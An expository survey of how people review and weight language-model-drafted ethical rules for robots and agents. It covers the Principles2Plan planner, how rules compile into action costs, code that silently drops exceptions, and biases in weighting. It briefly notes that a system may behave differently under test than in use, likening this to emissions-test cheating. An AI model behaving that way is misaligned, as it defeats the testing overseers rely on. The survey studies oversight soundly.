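# Human review of machine-generated normative rules: how people edit and weight rules before an AI system acts on them, and whether it helps

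## What it means to review a system's rules before it acts

A normative rule states what a system should, may or must not do in given circumstances. Until recently, people wrote such rules for robots and software by hand. Now a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can draft a list of specific rules from broad principles and a description of a job. In rule review, a person reads the draft, changes it and says how much each rule matters before the system acts on any of the rules. This reviewer is often an expert in the field where the system will work.

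Reviewing rules before a system acts is appealing because correcting one bad rule corrects every action that would have followed from it, although a bad edit also affects every action that follows from the edited rule.

### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between principles, rules and actions, using the case of a robot that helps a person dress at home. Respect for autonomy is a principle that applies in almost every situation but gives the robot little guidance on specific choices, such as whether to open the curtains. A rule derived from it might be that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

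Townsend and colleagues add an exception to this rule. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. Because a refusal can badly upset someone, they add another exception that has the robot open the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. They also suggest an exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody can see in. Each exception balances autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm for one kind of situation, and a reasonable person might have balanced them differently.

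This is slow work. In the process Townsend and colleagues propose, people derive every rule in consultation with carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users, and recheck each new exception for problems of its own. Townsend and colleagues do not expect the list of exceptions ever to be complete, and people stop when further refinement no longer adds anything relevant. The resulting rules also do not transfer well to other situations. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, where a passenger who urgently needs a hospital may justify an unauthorised shortcut but one on a leisure trip probably does not. In its working prototype, a language model drafts rules for the particular problem and a person corrects them.

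Machine drafting speeds up the typing and perhaps the search for exceptions. It leaves open which principle should win when two collide.

### The steps, in order

The process starts with the principles, a description of the setting, an account of what the system can perceive and do, and sometimes documents or examples of past decisions. The account of the system's abilities matters because, as Townsend and colleagues point out, a rule about facial expressions is no use to a robot that cannot recognise them.

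The model uses these inputs to generate rules in ordinary language, ideally with a reason for each. The reason helps the reviewer see which principle a rule is meant to serve, but the model also generates the reason, which can be as mistaken as the rule.

A reviewer can check whether each rule is right on its own, but also has to consider what the whole set of rules leaves out. Missing rules are harder to spot than wrong ones because nothing on the screen marks where they should be. A checklist helps reviewers find them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, list four kinds of content that instructions for an AI agent typically contain: the purposes of the job and their priority when they conflict; the limits on which actions, tools and data the agent may use; the values and commitments to consult when the specific rules do not settle a case;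 and the conditions under which the agent must hand control back to a person. They also suggest testing a draft on simulated behaviour before deployment to find cases it would mishandle.

The reviewer can then add, delete, rewrite, or reweight rules. Adding a rule fills a gap. Deleting one can widen what the system does as easily as narrow it. For example, if the reviewer deletes the exception for an undressed user, the robot will open the curtains every time. Reweighting keeps a rule's wording but changes its importance weight, a number that sets how much the rule counts against the others. The reviewer may want to make some rules hard constraints, which have no weight because no amount of benefit elsewhere should outweigh them.

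Rewriting is the most varied of the four, since the reviewer may alter a condition, an exception, a time limit or the required action. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot with a rule for falls. If the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. The exception respects autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule as written forbids the call when it is most needed. The revised version applies the exception only if the person is responsive. Even an edit of a few words can require engineers to revisit the system's inputs. Here, the robot must now be able to find out whether the person responds, for instance by asking if they are okay.

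After the edits, a person or program translates the rules into a form the system can execute. Calinescu and colleagues use a restricted language in which a rule consists of a triggering event, an optional condition, a response, an optional time limit and any exceptions, with every term tied to something the robot can sense or do. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a separate program that wraps around the working system and enforces the formal rules. A planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, usually with the lowest total penalty, can treat the rules as extra penalties on certain actions. With an agent built on a language model, the developer may paste the reviewed text into its instructions and leave the model to interpret the words.

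Translating a written rule into something the system can apply deserves more scrutiny than it tends to get, because the rule's meaning can change after the reviewer has signed off. For example, the word "undressed" in a rule has to become some threshold on the output of a camera system. A reviewer who approves the sentence but never sees the threshold hasn't checked how the system will decide that someone is undressed.

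Finally the system acts, and people look at what happened and revise. Baum and colleagues describe the whole process as a spiral of specification, running and inspection, and illustrate it with an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent has a decent reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group discovers what she failed to write down only when she sees this pattern.

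### How it differs from approving actions and rating outputs

The phrase "human in the loop" covers many arrangements. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) applies it to workers who label training data, people who mark email as spam, and drone operators. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such arrangements by what the person causes. The person is a gate if the system cannot proceed without their approval, and a switch if the system runs by default but they can redirect it. Baum and Laux count setting constraints in advance as a special form of the switch, which they call anticipatory. They distinguish it from ordinary design partly because someone can later revise the constraints in light of what the system did, so by that test a rule set that nobody can revise is ordinary design.

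In action approval, the system proposes a step and waits for a person to approve it. The person can stop an error at the last moment, with the actual circumstances in view, but this takes sustained attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver has to assess every decision point as an expert in the task would, keep track of a plan with many steps, and anticipate unintended outcomes, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can properly read it. They call it "approval fatigue" when people keep clicking but stop looking closely. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that if users have to step in repeatedly, it would make more sense to reconfigure or replace the system.

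Output rating happens after the system has acted. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. Judging a concrete answer is easier than imagining a hypothetical one. But the student has already read it, so the feedback can only improve later answers, and only if somebody uses it to adjust the system. Someone also has to infer from a low score which rule the answer broke. Mitchell and colleagues warn that checking outputs alone will not reliably catch an agent's errors. The distinction between approval and rating depends more on whether a decision has taken effect than on how much time has passed. If an organisation holds a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux class that with live oversight, since the person can still act before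 the decisions take effect.

Reviewing rules mainly requires foresight, because the reviewer reads a general sentence and has to imagine the situations it will apply to. Errors caught at this stage never happen. Rule review also works when there is no time to approve individual actions. Baum and Laux note that nobody can approve a self-driving car's emergency stop in time, but a person can set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. However, the reviewer can catch only problems that are visible in the text. If a robot's camera mistakes a dressed person for an undressed one, careful wording won't help.

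In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. She can reject the warning, which affects only that case, or raise the level of pressure fluctuation that triggers warnings, which changes how future cases are handled. She can also look up past failures to check that the new level would still have triggered warnings for them.

An organisation can combine these methods. In *AllotNet* (2026), a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid, a person sets the weights and can veto individual cases, and the model cannot reject anyone on its own. Baum and colleagues also want the rules to specify when an agent must stop and ask.

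### Three questions about improvement

Studies that conclude human review improved a system often conflate three claims: that the edited rules are better, that the system follows them, and that the system's behaviour improves by a standard independent of the reviewer. The third claim matters most to the people affected.

Judging whether the rules are better means comparing the edited version with the machine's draft. The answer is sometimes clear, as with the rule for falls, but often it isn't. Baum and colleagues accept that careful people, acting in good faith, may write different rules for much the same deployment. Rahwan goes further for systems with broad effects. He argues that if software for driverless cars trades the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, society has to settle the trade-off, and putting one expert or a group of experts in charge does not solve the problem.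 A reviewer can therefore consider a set of rules improved when the people affected by it consider it worse.

Whether a system follows its rules depends on how it is built, and Calinescu and colleagues check this in a separate stage, after the rules themselves have been checked. In their example, the engineers of a care robot inadvertently let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the call for help misses a sensible four-minute limit. Baum and colleagues separate failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection for a similar reason, since each points to a different place to look for the fault.

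A system can behave well without following a rule, so a better test is to change the rule and see whether the behaviour changes with it. This is roughly what philosophers of human control mean when they say that a system "tracks" a person's reasons. If the robot keeps the curtains closed with or without the privacy clause, the clause has no effect. A system may also behave differently under test than in use, which Rahwan compares to the software that let some cars pass emissions tests and pollute on the road.

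Testing whether review improves a system's behaviour requires a standard independent of the reviewer, such as how many people who fell got help in time, or the verdict of judges who never saw the edits. If a reviewer writes a rule and then scores the system on how well it follows that rule, the score will very likely rise, but the rise only measures obedience. To isolate the reviewer's contribution, a researcher also has to compare the system running on the edited rules with the same system running on the unedited draft. If the comparison is with a system that has no rules, the measured effect will include the model's work in drafting them.

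Review can improve a rule without improving the outcome. A better rule has no effect if the system ignores it, and even a robot that follows the rule faithfully may help nobody if it seldom detects a fall. If review makes a rule worse, the damage increases the more faithfully the system follows it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Because the three questions need different tests, the evidence is easiest to weigh when grouped by kind. A working prototype can show that the steps fit together, but not that people carry them out well. The arithmetic of importance weights shows how a given weight affects a decision, regardless of who chose it. Automated checks can prove that two rules conflict or that one is redundant, but a consistent set of rules may still be bad.

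Researchers can watch experts use a rule editor to see what they change and what they leave alone. To learn whether the changes help, researchers need controlled experiments in which some people edit the rules and others do not, and an outcome that the editors did not define. In other experiments, researchers alter the rules or weights inside a system and hold everything else fixed. These experiments are the best test of whether a system follows its rules, but the researchers often make the changes themselves, with no reviewer involved. Organisations that have used reviewed rules can report what happened under real conditions, but usually without a comparison group.

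Few studies follow a rule from its generation through human editing to its effect on the system's behaviour. Different researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, on different systems.

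## A working prototype: from ethical principles to a robot's plan

Principles2Plan combines most of these steps in one piece of software. A person supplies a planning problem and a few ethical principles, and a language model drafts specific rules. The person then edits and weights the rules, and a planner works out what the robot should do. Zhong and colleagues, of the University of New South Wales, described the software in December 2025 and demonstrated it a month later at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Singapore. They know of no earlier system that helps people derive rules from principles for this kind of planning.

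The prototype includes every step from generated rule to plan, but the published evidence covers only the machine's part, which is drafting the rules and writing the code.

### What a planner works with

A planner works only from a description of the world that someone has written for it. Researchers usually write this description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and split it into two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions available. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The problem file lists the objects involved, the starting situation and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal without violating any precondition.

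*Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) gives a small example in which a self-driving car has to take its passengers from their house to a hospital. It can use a slow side road, or it can use the highway, where it must stop at a toll and present an ID. If the car presents its own ID, it gets a fine. If it presents a false one, it avoids the fine but has lied. Presenting the false ID is an action with two preconditions (the car is at the toll and the barrier is closed) and two effects (the barrier is open and the car has lied). "Has lied" is a fact like any other, and it affects the plan only once someone assigns it a number.

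In Principles2Plan, that number becomes an action cost. Each action can have a cost of zero or more, and the planner searches for a plan whose actions have a low total cost. Ethics affects the plan only through these costs. Zhong and colleagues use an existing general-purpose planner called Fast Downward, so the same program can plan for a car or a care robot.

### From principles to two plans

The software has four pages. On the input page, the user uploads the domain and problem files and specifies the starting situation, any assumptions about the problem, and the principles to apply, such as privacy or beneficence (doing good to people). The user also picks a language model. To try the system, the user can load ready-made examples about self-driving cars, care of the elderly, or firefighting and rescue.

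The model then drafts rules in ordinary language. Each rule has ethical features, which label what is good or bad about the conduct it describes. For the car, one rule might attach dishonesty, a negative feature, to presenting a false ID, and another might attach beneficence to getting a patient to hospital sooner.

These rules appear in the rules editor, each with the model's explanation of why the rule is needed, given the problem and the principles. The user can add missing rules, remove inappropriate ones and rewrite the rest. Once the rules look right, the user gives each ethical feature a significance level from 1 to 5, which serves as its importance weight. The page highlights positive and negative features, and the user can click on a feature to adjust its level.

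Because the level belongs to a feature, a reviewer has to weigh each feature a rule involves, not just feel that the rule matters. For example, a rule that lets the car lie when a passenger is dying involves both dishonesty and saving a life, and the reviewer has to decide how much each counts.

Next, the model translates the edited rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL with constructs for ethical rules. The third page, a code editor, shows the code beside the ordinary-language rules so that the user can compare them. The user therefore reviews the rules twice, first to judge what they require and then to check that the code requires the same thing. The language model is not used after this translation. Conversion software rewrites the PDDL-Ethical code as plain PDDL with action costs and passes it to Fast Downward.

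The last page shows the planner's two plans side by side, one made with the ethical rules and one made from the user's original files, without them. This quickly shows whether the rules changed anything, but isolating the reviewer's contribution would take a third plan, made from the unedited draft. Identical plans are also hard to interpret, because the rules may have no bearing on this problem, the levels may be too low to matter, or the code may be wrong.

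### How a rule becomes a cost

The ethical rules in this system go back to *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, 2021), which introduced the ethical rule as a way to state preferences among ethically charged features. The aim was a single notation that could express several ethical theories, since planning tools offered no simple and direct way to represent any of them. Zhong and colleagues cite Jedwabny's doctoral thesis, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (2022), for PDDL-Ethical and for the conversion to plain PDDL.

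Jedwabny showed that a program can compile ethical rules into soft goals. A plan should achieve a soft goal when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Missing one makes the plan worse but still valid, whereas a plan that misses an ordinary goal is invalid.

Many planners handle action costs but not soft goals. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, convert soft goals into action costs by adding a cost for every soft goal that the plan misses. They don't reward the planner for meeting soft goals because that would require actions with negative costs, and their model of planning allows only costs of zero or more.

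Their method adds some bookkeeping actions to the end of each plan. An action called "end" closes the real part of the plan, after which the robot can do nothing further in the world. For every soft goal, the planner must then choose one of two actions. "Collect" is free but is available only if the plan achieved the goal. "Forgo" is available if the plan missed the goal, and it costs as much as the goal was worth. If $c(\pi)$ is the ordinary cost of a plan $\pi$ and $u(p)$ is the value of a soft goal $p$, the total after the bookkeeping is

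$$c(\pi') = c(\pi) + \sum_{p \text{ missed by } \pi} u(p)$$

Keyder and Geffner prove that this total equals a constant minus the plan's net value, which is the value of the soft goals it achieves minus its ordinary cost. The plan with the lowest total in the new problem is therefore the best plan in the original one. They extend the method to penalties, so that a plan also loses value if it ends in a state it should have avoided.

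The conversion works well in practice. Keyder and Geffner converted 110 benchmark problems and ran LAMA, an ordinary cost-based planner, on them. LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on nearly nine in ten. The best of the three planners built specifically for soft goals did so on about three in ten.

### An example in which a weight changes the plan

Jedwabny and colleagues give arriving at the hospital a value of 10, using the highway 5, a fine −6 and a lie −2. The side road scores 10, the highway with the car's own ID scores 10 + 5 − 6 = 9, and the highway with the false ID scores 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, so the car takes the highway and lies about its ID.

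These scores can be converted to penalties by making arrival compulsory, giving driving itself no penalty, and giving missing the highway a penalty of 5. The table shows each plan's total penalty with the original penalty for a lie and with that penalty changed to 6 for illustration.

| Plan | What the plan pays for | Total if a lie costs 2 | Total if a lie costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | Missing the highway (5) | 5 | 5 |
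| Highway, own ID | The fine (6) | 6 | 6 |
| Highway, false ID | The lie | 2 | 6 |

Lying scores best with a penalty of 2, but with a penalty of 6 the side road scores best and the car takes it. The switch happens at 5, where the two plans tie.

A reviewer who raises the penalty from 2 to 4 therefore doesn't change what the car does. The penalty's effect also depends on values that may be set in other rules. If the highway's value were only 3, a penalty of 4 would stop the lie.

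Zhong and colleagues do not say how they convert a significance level from 1 to 5 into a cost. The conversion can change which plan the planner chooses, even if the reviewer selects the same levels. For example, one plan might breach two rules at level 3 and another might breach one rule at level 5. If the cost equals the level, the first plan costs 6 and the second costs 5, so the planner chooses the second and breaches the level-5 rule. If the cost doubles with each level (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the first plan costs 8 and the second costs 16, so the planner chooses the first and follows the level-5 rule.

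This kind of vagueness about numbers is common. In their survey of the field, *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) found several systems that choose actions by numerical scores whose source is not specified. There are more careful ways to set weights, but a reviewer can't apply them sensibly without knowing how the planner will use the weights.

Costs also can't ban an action absolutely. Jedwabny and colleagues add a separate norm that prohibits lying, and they point out that the highest-scoring plan breaks it. If the planner treats the norm as a hard constraint, it rejects the false-ID plan whatever the weights are, and the side road wins by 10 to 9. Zhong and colleagues describe no setting for hard constraints in their rules editor. A reviewer who wanted an absolute ban could delete the false-ID action from the domain file, but that means editing PDDL.

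### How well the model drafts rules and code

*Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2026) describes the prototype's rule-generation method and reports tests on nine scenarios in three domains. The generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". The tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model from January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken it, so a current model would probably do better on both measures.

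Sentence-BERT is a program that converts sentences into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. To compare a generated rule with a reference rule, a researcher treats their lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. A score of 0.82 suggests the generated rules cover the right topics.

But a rule can address the right subject and still be wrong. The faulty and corrected versions of the care robot's rule for falls differ only in the condition that the person is responsive. They would very likely score well above 0.82 against each other, even though the faulty version leaves an unconscious person on the floor. Measures of this kind tend to be weak at the small words that decide what a rule permits, such as "not", "unless" and "only if".

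Scoring drafts against reference rules can also penalize good ones. If the reference rules reflect one reasonable way to balance privacy against safety, a draft that balances them differently but just as defensibly scores lower, and so does a draft with a good rule missing from the reference set. An average score also hides a single terrible rule, which can matter more than the other nine in a set of ten. To find out whether the rules are morally sound, researchers would need another method, such as having experts judge them without knowing who or what wrote them.

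Code generation failed in more than one case in six, and a person repaired some of the successes with "minimal manual edits." The test used only nine scenarios, which can't yield a success rate of 82.2% on their own, so the figure must include several attempts or several pieces of code per scenario. Zhong and colleagues call the results promising but not exceptional, and accept that the prototype may need more human intervention now than later versions will.

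Both numbers measure the model's output, so they don't show how much, if at all, a reviewer would improve it.

### When the code departs from the approved rule

Suppose a reviewer approves this rule for the car: do not present a false ID unless a passenger's life is in danger. The domain file was written with roads and tolls in mind, so it has no fact for a passenger in danger. When the model writes the code, it might drop the exception, or it might add a new fact, "life in danger", that the problem file never sets to true. Either version can be valid code that the planner runs without reporting an error.

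With a penalty of 6 for lying, the car takes the side road on a routine trip, as the reviewer intended. It also takes the side road when a passenger is dying, although the approved rule allows the faster route in an emergency. The user would notice the mistake from the two plans on the output page only if they happened to be testing an emergency.

This sort of error is common when language models write planning code. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a one-sentence constraint to each of several standard planning puzzles. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, one constraint was that anyone who moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The models either produced a plan directly or wrote formal code from which a solver could derive one. Adding the sentence often halved the share of correct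 plans. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, lost around 30%.

Huang and colleagues also let the models revise their code up to three times in response to error messages. Most of the errors that remained were errors of meaning, and in PDDL the most common was a missing or incorrect fact needed to express the constraint. A reviewer can't rely on the software to flag these mistakes, because the code still runs.

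The models also did worse with PDDL3 than with plain PDDL, even though PDDL3 has its own notation for constraints. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen less PDDL3 in training. Language models have presumably seen even less PDDL-Ethical, which dates from a 2022 thesis.

The error rates don't carry over directly to Principles2Plan, though. Huang and colleagues had the models write the whole formal description of each puzzle, while Principles2Plan starts from files the user supplies and has the model write only the ethical part. Their puzzles also contain no ethics, and a constraint about blocks is much clearer than a rule about dignity. The study supports the narrower point that a model can be given a clear sentence, produce code that runs, and still get the sentence wrong.

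A correct plan doesn't prove that the code is correct either, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a plan may happen to satisfy a constraint that the code fails to express. They checked 20 samples and found no instance of this, so it was rare in their puzzles. But they had matched every constraint by hand with a suitable problem. A reviewer who tries a rule on whatever problem is already loaded has no assurance that the problem is suitable for testing that rule.

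Keyder and Geffner's method checks soft goals and penalties in the state where the plan ends, so it can miss violations that happen earlier. If a robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed and closes them before it finishes, the plan incurs no penalty. To penalize the lapse, the code has to record it as a lasting fact, just as "has lied" stays true after the car has left the toll. A reviewer reading the rule in English has no reason to think of this requirement.

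Even when the code is faithful, the planner may not find the best plan. Some planners always find the lowest-cost plan if they finish, while others return the best plan they have found when time runs out. Keyder and Geffner discuss one planner that gave up every soft goal because its cost estimates were poor. If the soft goals were ethical rules, such a planner would produce a plan that reaches the hospital but ignores all of the rules.

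### Who can check the code

Zhong and colleagues intend the software for experts in ethically sensitive fields, researchers in AI ethics and robotics, and anyone else interested. They assume that users understand the basics of planning and know PDDL and PDDL-Ethical. They acknowledge that the intended users are unlikely to have this knowledge, and leave the problem for future work.

This is a serious gap, because the code page is where someone is supposed to catch mistranslations. A nurse can tell whether a rule about undressing is sensible but probably can't tell whether the code contains its exception, while a planning engineer who can read the code may not notice that the rule is bad. Placing the rules next to the code helps someone who understands both, but if the rules look right, anyone else will be tempted to approve code they can't check.

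An expert who can't read PDDL could test the code by describing a few situations, including one for each exception, writing down what the robot should do in each, and comparing her answers with the plans the code produces. This takes more work than looking at one pair of plans, but it would expose the dropped exception in the car's rule. Automatic checks for conflicts between rules would not catch it, because code with a missing exception can be consistent.

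Another option is to check the finished plan. The research group's page on machine ethics describes separate work that expresses ethical principles in formal logic to verify whether a plan is permissible. This check doesn't depend on the generated code being right, but someone first has to formalise the principle correctly, which raises the translation problem again.

Principles2Plan shows that a system can turn principles into rules, let a person edit them, and pass the edited rules to a standard planner in a form it can use. Zhong and colleagues report no user study, and the group's page lists no trial of the prototype with the experts it is meant for. It is therefore unknown how many bad rules a reviewer would catch, how long the review would take, or whether two reviewers would arrive at similar plans. The group plans to add dialogue and suggestions to the editor.

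## How importance weights are set and what they do to a decision

The significance levels in Principles2Plan are a simple version of a method that decision analysts have used for decades to choose between power plants, jobs or houses. A person puts a number on each criterion, and a formula turns the numbers into a choice. Most of what is known about how well people do this comes from decision analysis, and the newest evidence comes from scoring the answers of language models. No study in either field has tested reviewers who weight rules for a robot. The evidence shows how people set weights and how weights change a choice, but there is very little evidence on whether a reviewer's weights improve the robot's behaviour.

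### Adding, ranking and forbidding

A weighted sum gives an option $a$ the score

$$S(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, v_k(a)$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the importance weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k(a)$ is how well the option does on it. In the simplest version, $v_k(a)$ is 1 if the option meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The option with the highest score wins. With penalties, as in Principles2Plan, the lowest total wins.

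Suppose a resident falls in the bathroom and tells a care robot to stay outside. The robot has three rules: bring help fast (weight 5), protect privacy (3) and obey the resident (3). It can go in at once, which meets only the first rule, or wait at the door for a carer, which meets the other two. Going in scores 5 and waiting scores 3 + 3 = 6, so the robot waits.

But perhaps the resident gave the order only because she was undressed. Privacy and obedience then protect the same thing, and the rule set counts it twice. If a reviewer merges them into one rule with weight 3, going in wins by 5 to 3. The decision therefore depends on whether someone wrote one concern as one rule or two. If the resident also wants to decide how to handle a fall, obedience is a separate concern and both weights should count. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so the reviewer has to ask whether breaking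 one rule would still be wrong if the robot followed the other.

The two main alternatives to adding are a strict priority order and hard constraints. Under a strict priority order, the planner compares plans on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. With hard constraints, the planner first discards every plan that violates one, then compares the rest.

| How the rules combine | Going in | Waiting | What the robot does |
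|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, three rules | 5 | 6 | Waits |
| Weighted sum, privacy and obedience merged | 5 | 3 | Goes in |
| Strict priority, fast help first | Meets the top rule | Breaks the top rule | Goes in |
| Hard constraint against entering when told not to | Ruled out | Allowed | Waits |

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, sort the values that guide a robot's plans into ranked groups. Without a ranking, a method that just satisfies as many values as possible would treat killing people and leaving a door open as equally acceptable when the robot can't avoid both. They also rank the robot's own goals with these values, and suggest limiting how high a goal can rank so that it can't override safety.

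Ranking doesn't remove double counting. Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans within a group. The first is to count how many values each plan satisfies. If the care robot's three rules were in the same group, waiting would win by two to one. The second is to rank one plan above another only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. Neither plan beats the other by that test, so the robot needs another way to choose.

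A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights, as with 4, 2 and 1. This is impossible for a long list of rules on a scale with few levels, because enough minor breaches will outweigh a serious one. A strict order has the opposite fault, because the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on lower ones. For example, if fast help ranks above privacy and the planner measures speed in seconds, saving one second justifies any invasion of privacy.

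Hard constraints avoid both problems but can leave the robot without a plan. If one constraint requires help within four minutes and another forbids entering the bathroom, no plan may satisfy both, whereas a priority order would still return one. It makes sense to keep hard constraints few, check that they can all be met together, and use weights only for trade-offs the reviewer would accept. UK government guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), follows a similar sequence, in which analysts first discard any option that fails a minimum standard and then weight the criteria only for the remaining options.

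Adding scores also assumes that the value of meeting one criterion doesn't depend on the others. This assumption often fails for ethical rules. For example, an order to stay outside matters less if the resident who gave it has since lost consciousness, which is one reason an expert might want weights that vary with context. According to the UK guidance, one sign that criteria depend on each other is a participant answering "it depends on" when asked to score one.

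### What a weight measures

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), a doctoral thesis on how people set weights, defines a criterion's weight in a weighted sum as the relative importance of moving from the criterion's worst level to its best. People tend to read a weight more broadly, as how important the criterion is in general. Someone may sincerely say that salary is the most important thing about a job and still refuse a job that pays ten marks more but is worse in every other way, because the salaries differ too little to matter.

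The UK guidance makes the same point with the example of choosing a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have a low weight. The guidance tells analysts never to derive weights from importance alone. According to Parnell and Trainor (2009), many do so anyway because they don't know the mathematics behind the method.

Unlike a car buyer, who can see the cars, a reviewer sets weights before the system has produced any plans, so she doesn't know how much the plans will differ on each criterion. "Fast help" might mean two minutes instead of three, or two minutes instead of an hour. One solution is to put the range into the criterion, for example "help within two minutes rather than thirty", and have the software score plans between those points. Rules that a plan can only keep or break have the same problem, though it is less obvious, because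 breaking a privacy rule could mean a glimpse through a door or a video sent to strangers.

### Ways to ask for a weight

The quickest way to set weights is direct rating, where the reviewer scores each rule on a scale such as 1 to 5. This doesn't force any trade-offs, since the reviewer can rate every rule 5. If the reviewer instead divides a fixed total, say 100 points, among the rules, they can raise one only by lowering another. However, if somebody adds a rule later, its points have to come from the existing rules, including unrelated ones.

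Swing weighting asks the reviewer to compare improvements over each criterion's range, from worst to best. The reviewer first imagines a plan that does as badly as possible on everything: help takes thirty minutes, the robot walks in on an undressed resident, and it ignores her instructions. The criterion the reviewer would most want to fix gets 100. The others are scored against it, so an improvement that matters half as much gets 50. If fast help gets 100 and privacy and obedience get 60 each, the weights are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 3, as in the bathroom example. If every available plan brought help within a minute of the others, the possible improvement in speed would be smaller, and fast help should get less weight.

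In pairwise comparison, people judge which of two criteria matters more, and by how much, for every pair. They have to answer many more questions, but each is simpler, and software can detect if their answers contradict each other.

Whatever method is used to set the weights, analysts following the UK guidance change them afterwards to see whether the decision changes. In the guidance's example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when one criterion has half the total weight. If that criterion's weight is raised to 60% and the difference is taken from two others, C wins by 83 to 82.5. The care robot's decision changes around a weight of 6 for fast help. A reviewer unsure whether the weight should be 4 or 5 would get the same decision in this case either way, but for one unsure between 5 and 7, the choice would change what the robot does.

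### Where people's numbers go wrong

Experiments confirm that people neglect ranges when they set weights, and that swing weighting only partly corrects this. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range of outcomes at all. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions did respond, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports adjustments that were too small.

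Splitting a criterion also changes its weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988), people weighted three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. Under several weighting methods, objectives received significantly more total weight when they were described in more detail. One explanation, from *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust far enough. If so, one rule for fast help and one for the resident's wishes would each start with half the weight. Splitting the resident's wishes into a privacy rule and an obedience rule would raise their combined starting weight to two thirds.

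Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that group averages don't show what any individual did, and that averaging itself makes weights more equal. Pöyhönen then tested individuals and found that splitting a criterion did distort their weights, but could lower the criterion's total weight as well as raise it. The direction of the distortion is therefore less predictable than the early studies suggested.

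When a model drafts the rules, it also determines how many rules each concern is split into. If it drafts six rules about privacy and one about falls, privacy will probably end up with too much weight, even if the reviewer thinks carefully about every rule. Grouping the rules by concern and weighting the groups first should reduce double counting, though a reviewer can still misjudge the groups.

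A more basic problem is that the weights people give can depend on the method used to ask for them. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports an Internet experiment in which each person used five methods to weight criteria for decisions of their own choosing. The methods gave different weights, and Pöyhönen thinks the main reason is that people use numbers mostly to express a ranking. Told to start with 10 for the least important of four criteria, someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Told to start with 100 for the most important, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top criterion has 50% of the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

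If a reviewer gives dishonesty a weight of 4 and delay a weight of 2, she may mean only that dishonesty is worse, but the planner may treat one lie as equal to two delays. Pöyhönen recommends combining methods, letting people see the results while they are still setting weights, and having an analyst guide them. For rule review, this would mean showing the reviewer a few resulting plans next to the weights.

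### When equal weights do nearly as well

If people are this bad at setting weights, it might be better not to ask them to. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes a strong case that precise weights often matter less than people expect. It compares several ways of predicting an outcome from the same information, including the intuition of human judges, regression (a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases), formulas with equal weights, and formulas with random weights that have the correct sign (positive or negative). The table gives correlations with the real outcome in four of the comparisons, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is useless.

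| What they predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
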